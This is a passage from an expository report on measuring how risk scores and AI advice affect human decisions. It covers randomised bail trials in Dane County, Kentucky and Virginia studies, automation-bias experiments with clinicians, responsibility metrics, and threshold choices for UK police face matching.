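*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the number was even. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation and the history behind them. The judge had a police affidavit about the arrest in every case. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests, all heard by one judge.

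Staff also calculated the recommendations that the judge never saw, so researchers can compare the two groups case by case. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give the counts in a preprint discussed below.

| Judge's decision | PSA's recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
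| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

Agreement with the PSA rose from 69.9% without the printout to 75.5% with it, an increase of about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). But the judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group, so the printout changed which defendants had to pay cash bail but hardly changed how many did.

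### A known difference between two unknown rates

Whether the changed decisions were better is harder to establish, because of selective labels. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the published version of the preprint, solve part of the problem. They describe each case with four variables:

- Z is 1 if the judge sees the PSA and 0 otherwise.
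- A is 1 if the PSA recommends cash bail and 0 if it recommends a signature bond.
- D is 1 if the judge requires cash bail and 0 if the judge gives a signature bond.
- Y is 1 if the person goes on to commit a new crime and 0 otherwise. (The researchers repeat the analysis for missed court dates and violent crime.)

D(1) is the decision the judge would make with the PSA, and D(0) the decision without it. Y(0) is what the person would do on a signature bond, which nobody sees if the judge requires cash. A false positive is cash bail for someone with Y(0) = 0, and a false negative is a signature bond for someone with Y(0) = 1.

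The method requires random assignment of whether the judge sees the PSA, with every case having some chance of each condition. One case must not affect another, which is why the researchers use only first arrests. Finally, showing the judge the PSA must not affect the defendant's conduct except through the bail decision.

Random assignment means that the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond is the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of those people either gets a signature bond, in which case the records show their good behaviour, or gets cash bail and becomes a hidden false positive. If the group with the PSA has more of the visible people, it must have fewer of the hidden ones, by exactly the same amount:

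**Pr(D(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0) − Pr(D(0) = 1, Y(0) = 0) = Pr(D(0) = 0, Y(0) = 0) − Pr(D(1) = 0, Y(0) = 0).**

Everything on the right is in the court's records. False negatives are there too, so the trial reveals the change in total error.

For example, in the counts that Imai and colleagues published, 22.4% of people without the PSA got a signature bond and committed a new crime, and 52.4% got one and did not. With the PSA, these figures were 21.3% and 53.1%. False negatives therefore fell by 1.1 points and false positives by 0.7, which makes a total drop in misclassification of 1.7 points, allowing for rounding. The margin of error on this simple comparison is about seven points either way, so the result is consistent with no effect, a modest improvement or modest harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for differences between cases, also found no significant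 change in misclassification.

The judge's own error rate remains unknown. Anywhere from none to all of the 238 people who got cash bail without the PSA could have been false positives. On those data alone, the judge was wrong between 22% and 48% of the time.

The last assumption is the most open to doubt. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the printout, and a defendant who hears about a high score from a lawyer might behave differently. The PSA also comes with recommendations about monitoring, which the judge can add to a signature bond. If the printout led to more monitoring and the monitoring prevented crimes, an analyst using this method would wrongly attribute the reduction to better bail decisions.

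### The tool without the judge

No group in the trial had its bail set by the PSA alone. But the judge and the PSA would have made the same mistakes wherever they agreed, so only the disagreements matter for comparing them. There were 284 disagreements among the cases where the judge didn't see the PSA printout. In 195 of these, the judge gave a signature bond where the PSA recommended cash, and the records show what those people did. In the other 89, the judge required cash where the PSA recommended a signature bond, so we don't know what those people would have done on a signature bond, Y(0).

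The missing outcomes limit the comparison but don't prevent it. Following the PSA could have spared at most 89 people an unnecessary cash bail. If more than 89 of the 195 people stayed out of trouble, the PSA alone must produce more false positives than the judge, whatever the 89 people with missing outcomes would have done. That seems likely, since about three-quarters of the people in the study had no new crime on record. Ben-Michael and colleagues tighten the limits by using both groups and the details of each case, and find substantially more false positives for the PSA alone. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant.

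Whether the PSA alone is worse overall depends on how bad each error is considered to be. For new crime, the data clearly show the judge doing better only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime by someone on a signature bond. If the two errors are equally bad, the data don't settle which does better overall. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data clearly showed the PSA doing better.

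Not all of this is due to the scores, because "PSA alone" here means the PSA's scores combined with the county's framework. That framework recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in 25%. A more lenient framework would have produced fewer false positives from the same scores.

The same method can assess any rule that an analyst can run on the stored cases, even one that no judge ever saw. Ben-Michael and colleagues used it to assess Llama 3, a language model now well out of date, and found that the model, too, was harsher than the judge.

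### The final results

Those findings come from about 40% of the cases in the trial. Danser and colleagues reported the final results in January 2024, after randomisation had ended in late 2019 and cases had been followed for two years. The PSA again moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available, compared with 58% when it was not.

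With the PSA, 28% of cases involved a new crime, and without it 27% did, a difference that was not significant. The trial also found no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

One of the two tentative explanations Danser and colleagues offer is that the PSA did not sort people well by risk in Dane County, where people with very different scores missed court at similar rates. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research* defends the tool's accuracy with results from Pierce County, where the PSA had an AUC of 0.61 for new crime. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who committed a new crime had a higher score than one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The organisation says 0.61 is within the typical range for pretrial tools. That may be true, but a tool with an AUC of 0.61 is not very accurate.

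The other explanation is that bail itself had little effect. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on, say, a low cash bail. The earlier analysis counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, even if they would offend on cash bail too, so a "correct" decision can prevent nothing. If the 5% estimate is right, even a perfect score could have prevented few crimes through bail.

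The county ended the randomization before these results were available. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a December memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that the county would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. After that date, there was no randomly chosen group without it.

### Kentucky added a recommendation and kept the score

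The Dane County judge saw scores and recommendations on the same printout, so the trial cannot show which of them changed the decisions. A reform in Kentucky separated the two. Judges there already had risk predictions when a new policy in June 2011 recommended against money bail for everyone with low or moderate predicted risk. The state did not change how it calculated risk.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) first compared the change in decisions for low- and moderate-risk cases with the change for high-risk cases, which got no new recommendation. This difference-in-differences design assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the recommendation. Decisions without money bail rose by 50% in the group with the recommendation. Albright then looked only at cases close to the line between moderate and high risk. Judges had treated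 the two sides differently even before the reform, so she subtracted the old gap from the new one and found an increase of around 40%.

The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, so two things changed at once for judges who had been ignoring them. To find out how common this was, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. She found that judges had been using the labels in about 80% of cases before the reform. After allowing for the other cases, she attributes an increase of 30–40% in marginal cases to the recommendation itself.

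As a further check, she looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge learns nothing new about them from a "low risk" label, yet bail without money still rose by about 15 percentage points.

If judges used the tool only to learn about risk, adding a recommendation based on a prediction they already had should not have changed their decisions. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because a judge who follows one can share responsibility for a bad result with whoever wrote it. Her results fit that explanation but do not reveal judges' motives. A substantial part of the change came from a policy choice, and researchers who treated the prediction and the recommendation as a single "algorithm" would wrongly attribute that part to the model.

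The recommendation's effect still depended on the judges. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to it.

Kentucky also had a programme that released low-level arrestees automatically, without a judge. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) found that it cut total hours in detention by 43% and raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points, with a small and insignificant effect on rearrests. Because the programme left no discretion to an operator, these results are much easier to attribute to the policy.

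### Two answers from Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores to help divert low-risk nonviolent offenders from jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) measured the effect in two ways and got seemingly contradictory results.

They first compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the threshold for a diversion recommendation. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, assumes that people with nearly equal scores are alike in everything except the recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

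They then compared offenders who were eligible for risk assessment with offenders who were not, before and after the courts adopted it. For nonviolent offenders, the net effect on incarceration and sentence length was close to zero. They also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Both results can be right, because judges shifted jail time from people with low scores to people with high ones. Someone who just missed the threshold can reasonably argue that the recommendation affected their sentence, but a claim that the tool increased incarceration of nonviolent offenders across Virginia would fail. The two results also use different baselines. Comparing people just above and just below the threshold cannot show what would have happened without the tool, because both groups had risk scores.

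Stevenson and Doleac also estimated separately how the rule and the judges' discretion affected young defendants. Age counts heavily in the score. If judges had followed every recommendation, the incarceration rate of young defendants would have risen by a simulated 15 percentage points relative to older ones. The actual rise was 4 points, because judges were often lenient with young defendants who had high scores. This leniency may also help explain why the tool did not reduce crime. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

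### What each comparison isolates

Some researchers use differences between judges to estimate how many detained people would have been rearrested if released. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 cases each to a lenient judge and a strict one. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 200 are rearrested. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 120 are rearrested. If the lenient judge would also have released everyone the strict one did, the 200 additional people account for 80 rearrests. So 60% of them would not have been rearrested, and the strict judge was detaining them unnecessarily. Researchers can't use this comparison to estimate the rearrest rate for the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detained.

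In a staggered roll-out, courts adopt a tool at different times, and researchers compare the early adopters with courts still waiting. This comparison measures the combined effect of the tool and everything that arrives with it, including training and new paperwork. It can mislead if courts volunteer to go first because their results are already changing.

The cheapest method is to replay old cases under a new threshold or rule, like the log check in the last section. It can mislead badly when operators do not respond as assumed. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), Kentucky's release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation after risk assessment became mandatory. It rose by 4, from 63% to 67%. (This is a different measure from Albright's, since people with money bail can pay it and go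 home.)

| Design | What it isolates | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Random access to the tool | The effect of showing the operator the whole package | The tool affects outcomes only through the recorded decision, if the aim is to compare errors |
| Discontinuity at a threshold | The effect of crossing the line, for people near it | Nothing else changes at the line |
| Staggered roll-out | The effect of adopting the tool and everything that comes with it | Early and late adopters would have followed the same trend |
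| Lenient and strict decision-makers | Hidden outcomes of people whom only some would release | Random assignment, and strict judges release nobody whom lenient ones would detain |
| Replay of old cases | Changes in flags or recommendations | Operators' responses, if the aim is to predict decisions |
| Bounds | The range of effects consistent with the data | Fewer assumptions, at the price of a less exact answer |

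For dividing responsibility, the discontinuity is the most useful of these methods for judging a threshold, and random access is the best for judging whether to have the tool at all. Neither can replace the other. Researchers could separate the layers directly by comparing three randomly assigned groups, one with no tool, one with scores only, and one with scores and recommendations.

### Changing the rule without making things worse

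A county that thinks its threshold of 5 is too strict might want to know what would happen at 6. In Dane County, the framework always gives the same recommendation for the same inputs. Outside the automatic rules, a person with a new-crime score of 5 never gets a signature-bond recommendation, so there is no record of how a judge would respond to one. Standard methods for learning better rules from old data require that each case had some chance of a different recommendation.

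In their 2021 paper on safe policy learning, Ben-Michael and colleagues deal with this by considering every model of the outcomes that fits the data and satisfies certain assumed restrictions. They then look for the rule that improves most on the existing one under the least favourable of these models. If no alternative is reliably better, they keep the existing rule. By allowing for sampling error, the county can limit the probability that a new rule makes things worse.

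Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to the PSA's violence flag and found that the county could safely flag fewer people if it gave a low enough weight to a new violent crime. At a high weight, the method kept the existing flag. For the framework's choice between cash bail and a signature bond, the data were too noisy to justify any change.

"Safe" here means unlikely to be worse than current practice, given the chosen costs. This standard puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a change, which favours whoever set the first threshold. The comparison with the judge suggests that the recommendations of the county's framework lead to more unnecessary cash bail, so the result is not a defence of the framework.

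### One close call

The Associated Press (2019) reported on a Dane County hearing for a man who had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. Commissioner Brian Asmus called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, saying he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". He might have ordered the same bond without the assessment, although his words make it sound as if the assessment decided the matter.

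In the interim data, when the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge gave one 89% of the time after seeing the recommendation and 85% without seeing it. The formula for the probability of necessity implies that between 4% and 17% of the signature bonds given after the judge saw such a recommendation would not have been given without it, before allowing for sampling error. If seeing the recommendation never makes a judge harsher, the figure is 4%. These are averages, and the figure is probably higher for close calls, but the trial cannot establish it for this hearing.

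Attributing a later crime to the PSA would be even harder, because it would require showing that the judge would otherwise have demanded cash and that cash bail would have prevented the crime. Imai and colleagues call people preventable if they would offend on a signature bond but not under cash bail, and risky if they would offend under either decision. Someone who offends on a signature bond could belong to either group, because nobody can observe the same person under both decisions. With further assumptions, researchers can estimate the size of each group, but none of these designs can show which group a particular person belongs to.

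## How much of the outcome depends on the person reviewing the score?

Seeing the PSA changed only a small share of the Dane County judge's decisions. Other operators have far less information of their own than a judge with a police affidavit, or far less time to use it. When they get a case wrong, they have either followed a wrong score or overridden a right one.

### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this effect from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell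 from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, and few hospitals would knowingly use a tool that is wrong 30% of the time, so these figures probably overstate the problem in practice.

In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, cardiologists made the opposite mistake and relied too little on the AI. It gave a high probability to every case of severe stenosis, a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. Five cardiologists working without it had a misdiagnosis rate of 20.6%, and seeing its output lowered the rate only slightly. Most of their errors involved a type of severe stenosis with a low pressure gradient across the valve, and persisted even when the AI's output indicated the correct diagnosis. Telling doctors to trust AI less, which might have helped the radiologists,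 would have made these cardiologists less accurate.

A tool can also mislead people in some cases while improving their work overall. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Wrong advice overturned a correct first answer at a rate of about 7%, but average performance improved. A patient harmed by one of those reversals could fairly blame the advice, even though patients as a group would be worse off without it.

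### Wrong amount of trust, or trust in the wrong cases?

A reviewer who follows a tool that is right 95% of the time can make a sensible decision and still be wrong. Researchers often define appropriate reliance as accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so that decision would count as inappropriate reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the reviewer with an ideal decision maker who has the same information. It defines the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the reviewer goes with the tool.

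Suppose a reviewer and a tool disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, so exactly one of them is right each time. In 60 cases the file is complete and the tool is right 80% of the time. In the other 40, records are missing and the tool is right 30% of the time.

| Who decides, and how | Times the tool is followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's own answer every time | 0 | 40 |
| Tool's answer every time | 100 | 60 |
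| Ideal reviewer, who follows the tool only on complete files | 60 | 76 |
| Ideal reviewer who has to follow the tool 80 times | 80 | 68 |
| Actual reviewer, who follows the tool 80% of the time on both kinds of file | 80 | 56 |

The better of the two simple strategies gets 60 right, and the ideal reviewer gets 76, so combining the two sources of advice well is worth 16 correct decisions. Guo and colleagues measure both kinds of loss as fractions of this gain:

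**Reliance loss = (76 − 68) / 16 = 0.5**

**Discrimination loss = (68 − 56) / 16 = 0.75**

Reliance loss comes from following the tool too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The two losses add up to more than 1 here because the reviewer did worse than someone who always followed the tool.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did over-rely on it, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions, which a general warning to be sceptical would not fix. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an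 ideal reviewer would have gained little from adding human judgement.

The split helps locate a failure, but it doesn't establish who is responsible. If the reviewer's screen doesn't show that records are missing, much of the discrimination loss comes from the screen's design. Calculating the split also requires the reviewer's answer from before they saw the tool's advice, and many workplaces never record that answer.

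An interface can change how people make decisions without changing their accuracy. In the experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people applied a strict threshold of their own when the interface gave no recommendation and a looser one when it did, but their accuracy stayed the same. Institutions that choose an interface may therefore also be changing a second threshold, which operators apply themselves.

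### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how much of the decision comes from the human at all. Let Y be the machine's classification and X the operator's action. For a system in which the operator has the final say, the human share is

**H(X | Y) / H(X), where H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).**

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 for an outcome that is certain and 1 for a fair coin toss. H(X) is the uncertainty about what the operator will do, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. If the operator always follows the machine's recommendation, no uncertainty remains and the human share is 0. If the operator's actions are unrelated to the machine's output, the share is 1.

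For example, the invented agency's model flags 2,320 of 20,000 people at the low threshold, and reviewers can only approve or refuse those flags.

| Reviewers | Flags refused | True cases among them | H(X) | H(X given Y) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 304 | 0 | 0.472 | 0.065 | 14% |
| Careful | 1,064 | 0 | 0.338 | 0.115 | 34% |
| Refusing at random | 1,064 | about 367 | 0.338 | 0.115 | 34% |

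The ratio measures how far human actions depart from the machine's output, regardless of whether the departures are correct. Careful reviewers have a larger share than hasty ones, but reviewers who refused the same number of flags at random would have the same 34% share while turning away about 367 true cases.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students in a simulated factory. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with help from a machine that showed a red or green light. The task was easy for half of the students and hard for the rest, and every student worked with both a weak and a strong machine. The predicted share is calculated as if the students used the machine perfectly rationally, and the measured share comes from what they did. The felt share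 comes from the students' ratings of their own contribution, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student and machine | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak student, weak machine | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak student, strong machine | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong student, weak machine | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong student, strong machine | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Three of the four predictions were fairly close. The exception was the weak students with the strong machine, who were predicted to contribute 12% but contributed 46%. They overestimated their own ability and ended up less accurate than the machine alone. Even so, their sense of how much they had contributed was the lowest of any group.

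Douer and Meyer conclude that people working with much better machines will almost inevitably contribute little, even when they are formally in charge. They give the example of a weapons operator who is in the loop but contributes nothing, because the job is to sit in an isolated room and press a button to authorise fire whenever a light comes on.

That is a good argument against taking comfort from the operator's presence. It is a weaker argument for blaming the machine, because somebody built the room. The operator has no influence because the designers provided no other information and no reason to refuse. Douer and Meyer themselves describe a "double bind" in which an institution gives someone a duty without the authority to carry it out. (Such a person can still end up taking the blame, as what critics call a moral crumple zone.)

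The paper's own second experiment supports the objection. Thirty students did the hard version of the task with two strong machines that differed only in their thresholds. One wrongly flagged 13% of good items and the other 65%. The predicted human share rose from 12% with the first machine to 73% with the second, and the measured share rose from 43% to 85%. The students were equally skilled with both machines, and the machines distinguished good items from bad equally well, so the change in the human share came from the choice of threshold.

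The ratio is an average over many decisions, so it can't be used to judge a single one. For that, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose a score for how reasonable an action was, given what the operator knew at the time:

**Reasonableness = e^(U(action taken) − U(best action)),**

where U is expected utility. The best action scores 1, and an action one unit worse scores 0.37. But if the analyst measures the same loss in units ten times as large, it becomes 0.1 and the score rises to 0.90. The score is useful for comparing operators on a common scale, but 0.37 has no fixed meaning in a disciplinary hearing.

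### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Institutions often rely on operators to notice when a tool stops working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026). They told 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The AI's advice was right 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

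The participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, a technique known as cognitive forcing. This did not help overall. In the last block, this group was 52% accurate, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell over the four blocks, but the accuracy of those answers did not decline significantly, which suggests that the recordings had not become harder and that bad advice was leading people to abandon correct answers.

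The experiment has several limits. The advice only became less reliable, and did so much faster than it probably would in a hospital. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, so they cannot separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the bad advice. Participants had no patient to examine and almost no other clinical information. A real doctor would have more evidence against a wrong recommendation, but also more distractions.

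Judging first still helps with attribution because it leaves a record. If a doctor wrote "abnormal", saw the AI's "normal" and switched, an investigator knows that the advice probably changed the doctor's answer. Whether the doctor should have noticed that the tool was failing is a separate question. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect malfunctions because they can monitor results across many patients. If a hospital had no such monitoring, it should bear most of the responsibility for a long-running malfunction.

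### When the operator's error is a policy choice

Review time is the most obvious condition that institutions control. AHRQ, a US government health agency, says automation bias is a particular risk under time pressure or high workload. The experimental evidence is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues put a time limit on half of their images and found that automation bias became no more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger. They cite earlier research showing that time pressure increased reliance on machines in some cases and reduced it in others. An operator's claim to have been rushed is therefore relevant, but it does not prove that more time would have prevented the error.

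The number of alerts affects how much time operators have for each one and what they learn to expect. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trades after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer question whether people should always have to resign in such cases, because many warning systems produce so many false alarms that staff stop responding to them. At the invented agency, moving from the high threshold to the low one more than halves the time reviewers have for each flag and increases the share of flags that are mistaken. The officials who lowered the threshold may therefore have made review hasty, even though they didn't change the rules for reviewing.

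Small amounts of extra work also affect reviewers' decisions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Requiring a written reason for overrides but not approvals might well have a similar effect. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference, though it was only £0.75. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so choosing reviewers is also a policy decision.

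Training is a popular remedy, but it has limits. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a trial in which AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those given deliberately wrong suggestions in three cases averaged 73.3% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free suggestions. The newsletter concludes that automation bias goes deeper than education. The trial can't establish that because it had no untrained group for comparison, but it does suggest that a hospital can't clear itself of responsibility just by showing that its doctors were trained.

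Penalties can make following the tool safer for the operator even when it isn't best for the patient. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on mock malpractice trials of radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI had flagged the problem (72.9% in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case) than when it had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer sided with the patient when they learned the AI's error rate. Radiologists who expect such verdicts have a reason to order an unnecessary scan when they disagree with a flag, so it would be unfair to blame the resulting false positives on their judgement alone.

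One way to separate personal failure from working conditions is to compare a reviewer with other competent people who have the same screen, time and training. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the advice was wrong, so it would be hard to blame any one of them. If an agency assigns flags to reviewers at random and one of them approves far more mistaken flags than the others, the case for individual fault is much stronger. But if everyone in an office approves everything, no one will stand out, even if they are all at fault. To find out whether the staff or the workload is to blame, the agency would have to change the workload for some reviewers and see whether their decisions improve.

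## What changes when the same face-matching system is run at a different threshold?

In autumn 2024 British police raised the threshold on a national face-matching system, then reversed the decision the following month. The algorithm did not change, so the episode comes close to isolating the threshold's effect. Laboratory tests of the same algorithm at several settings provide some figures the police have not published.

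### Searching 19 million custody photographs

The system searches the Police National Database, which UK forces use to share intelligence. An officer submits a probe image, which is a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media. An algorithm from the German company Cognitec compares it with about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain, and returns the closest candidates.

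According to a government *Summary* (2025), a trained operator should then review the candidates and pass any confirmed match to an investigating officer, who should review it again. Both must treat the result as intelligence, not evidence, and look for corroboration before anyone acts on it. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

Officials can set the length of the candidate list and the threshold. Without a threshold, the system always returns somebody, even when the person in the picture has never been arrested. Two rates describe how well a threshold works:

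**True positive identification rate = searches that return the right person / searches for people who are in the database**

**False positive identification rate = searches that return anybody above the threshold / searches for people who are not in the database**

Precision also depends on the base rate, here the share of searches in which the person in the picture has a custody photograph.

False positives in a database search also harm different people than those from a live camera. Shaun Thompson had walked past a live camera, but someone wrongly matched in a database search may have been at home in another city, and is at risk because the police kept an old photograph. The group rates below are based on the group of the person in the probe image. The people wrongly returned usually, but not always, belong to the same group.

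### Five settings of one algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests using photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and about 180,000 reference images, nearly all real custody photographs. Researchers ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the top candidate was the right person in all but three of the searches for people in the database.

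| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removes every false positive but lowers the true match rate by about 7 percentage points. Raising it only to 0.85 cuts the false positive rate by more than 90% and lowers the true match rate by 1.6 points.

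The system also misses more matches for some racial groups than for others. At a threshold of 0.90, it finds 97.9% of Asian people who are in the database, 91.3% of White people and 86.9% of Black people. A strict threshold protects Black people from false matches but makes the system worse at identifying Black suspects, which matters to crime victims.

Press reports often give the bias as a ratio. At a threshold of 0.80, false positives are almost 100 times as common in searches for Black women as in searches for White women. At 0.70 the ratio is only about five, but a search for a Black woman is seven times as likely to return a wrong person as it is at 0.80. Anyone who chose a threshold to minimise the ratio would therefore pick one of the worst settings for Black women. The gap at 0.80 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the ratio is imprecise because the 0.04% rate for White people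 has a standard error of 0.04%, which suggests it comes from a single volunteer.

Who gets wrongly matched also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated that, at a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 37% of the top wrong candidates if police searched for equal numbers of men and women from each ethnic group. If searches followed the pattern of arrests, Black women would make up 9% of these candidates, even though they account for only about 1% of those arrests.

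### A month at the higher threshold

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from an earlier laboratory review. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads and got the order reversed the next month.

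The public and the data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias more than a year later, in December 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it was disappointing not to have been told earlier.

The police had a serious argument against the higher threshold. According to council documents, it reduced bias by race, age and sex but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". A missed match can leave a dangerous person free. The *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes a search that, within ten minutes, identified a man who had forced his way into a vulnerable woman's home, and another that led to a man who admitted burgling 79 properties. The Home Office also says the algorithm makes no decisions, because trained people review every result. As of November 2025, forces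 had not reported to the council any wrongful arrests from these searches.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept the bias. The police and crime commissioners of England and Wales agreed that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but attributed this more to luck than to design.

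The published figures do not show how many of the lost leads were correct, and both sides need that number. Out of every 1,000 searches, the higher threshold left 420 more with no candidates. If half of those searches would have returned the right person at the lower threshold, the police gave up 210 correct leads to avoid 210 searches that returned only wrong people, and the reversal is easy to defend. If only one in 20 would have, the police gave up 21 correct leads to avoid 399 such searches, and supporters of the reversal would have to consider a missed match at least 19 times as bad as a search that returns only wrong people.

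A Scottish figure suggests that few of the lost leads may have been correct. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches, about 2%. If that rate held across the UK, at most 20 of the 420 lost leads could have been correct. This evidence is weak because the count combines two databases, one of them used in child abuse investigations, and may miss leads that detectives never reported back. The council could have obtained much better evidence by having operators review a sample of the searches that stopped returning possible matches at the higher threshold.

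The case for the lower threshold also depends on how well operators review the candidates it returns. If an operator rejects each wrong candidate within a minute, finding one burglar is worth 20 wrong candidates. If some of those people are arrested, the harm is much greater.

### What a better algorithm would have changed

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), researchers tested it with the same volunteers and custody photographs. The highest score for two different people was 3,051 and the lowest for two pictures of the same person was 3,981. Any threshold between them gave perfect results for every group. (The laboratory excluded comparisons between a pair of identical twins, who scored like a single person.)

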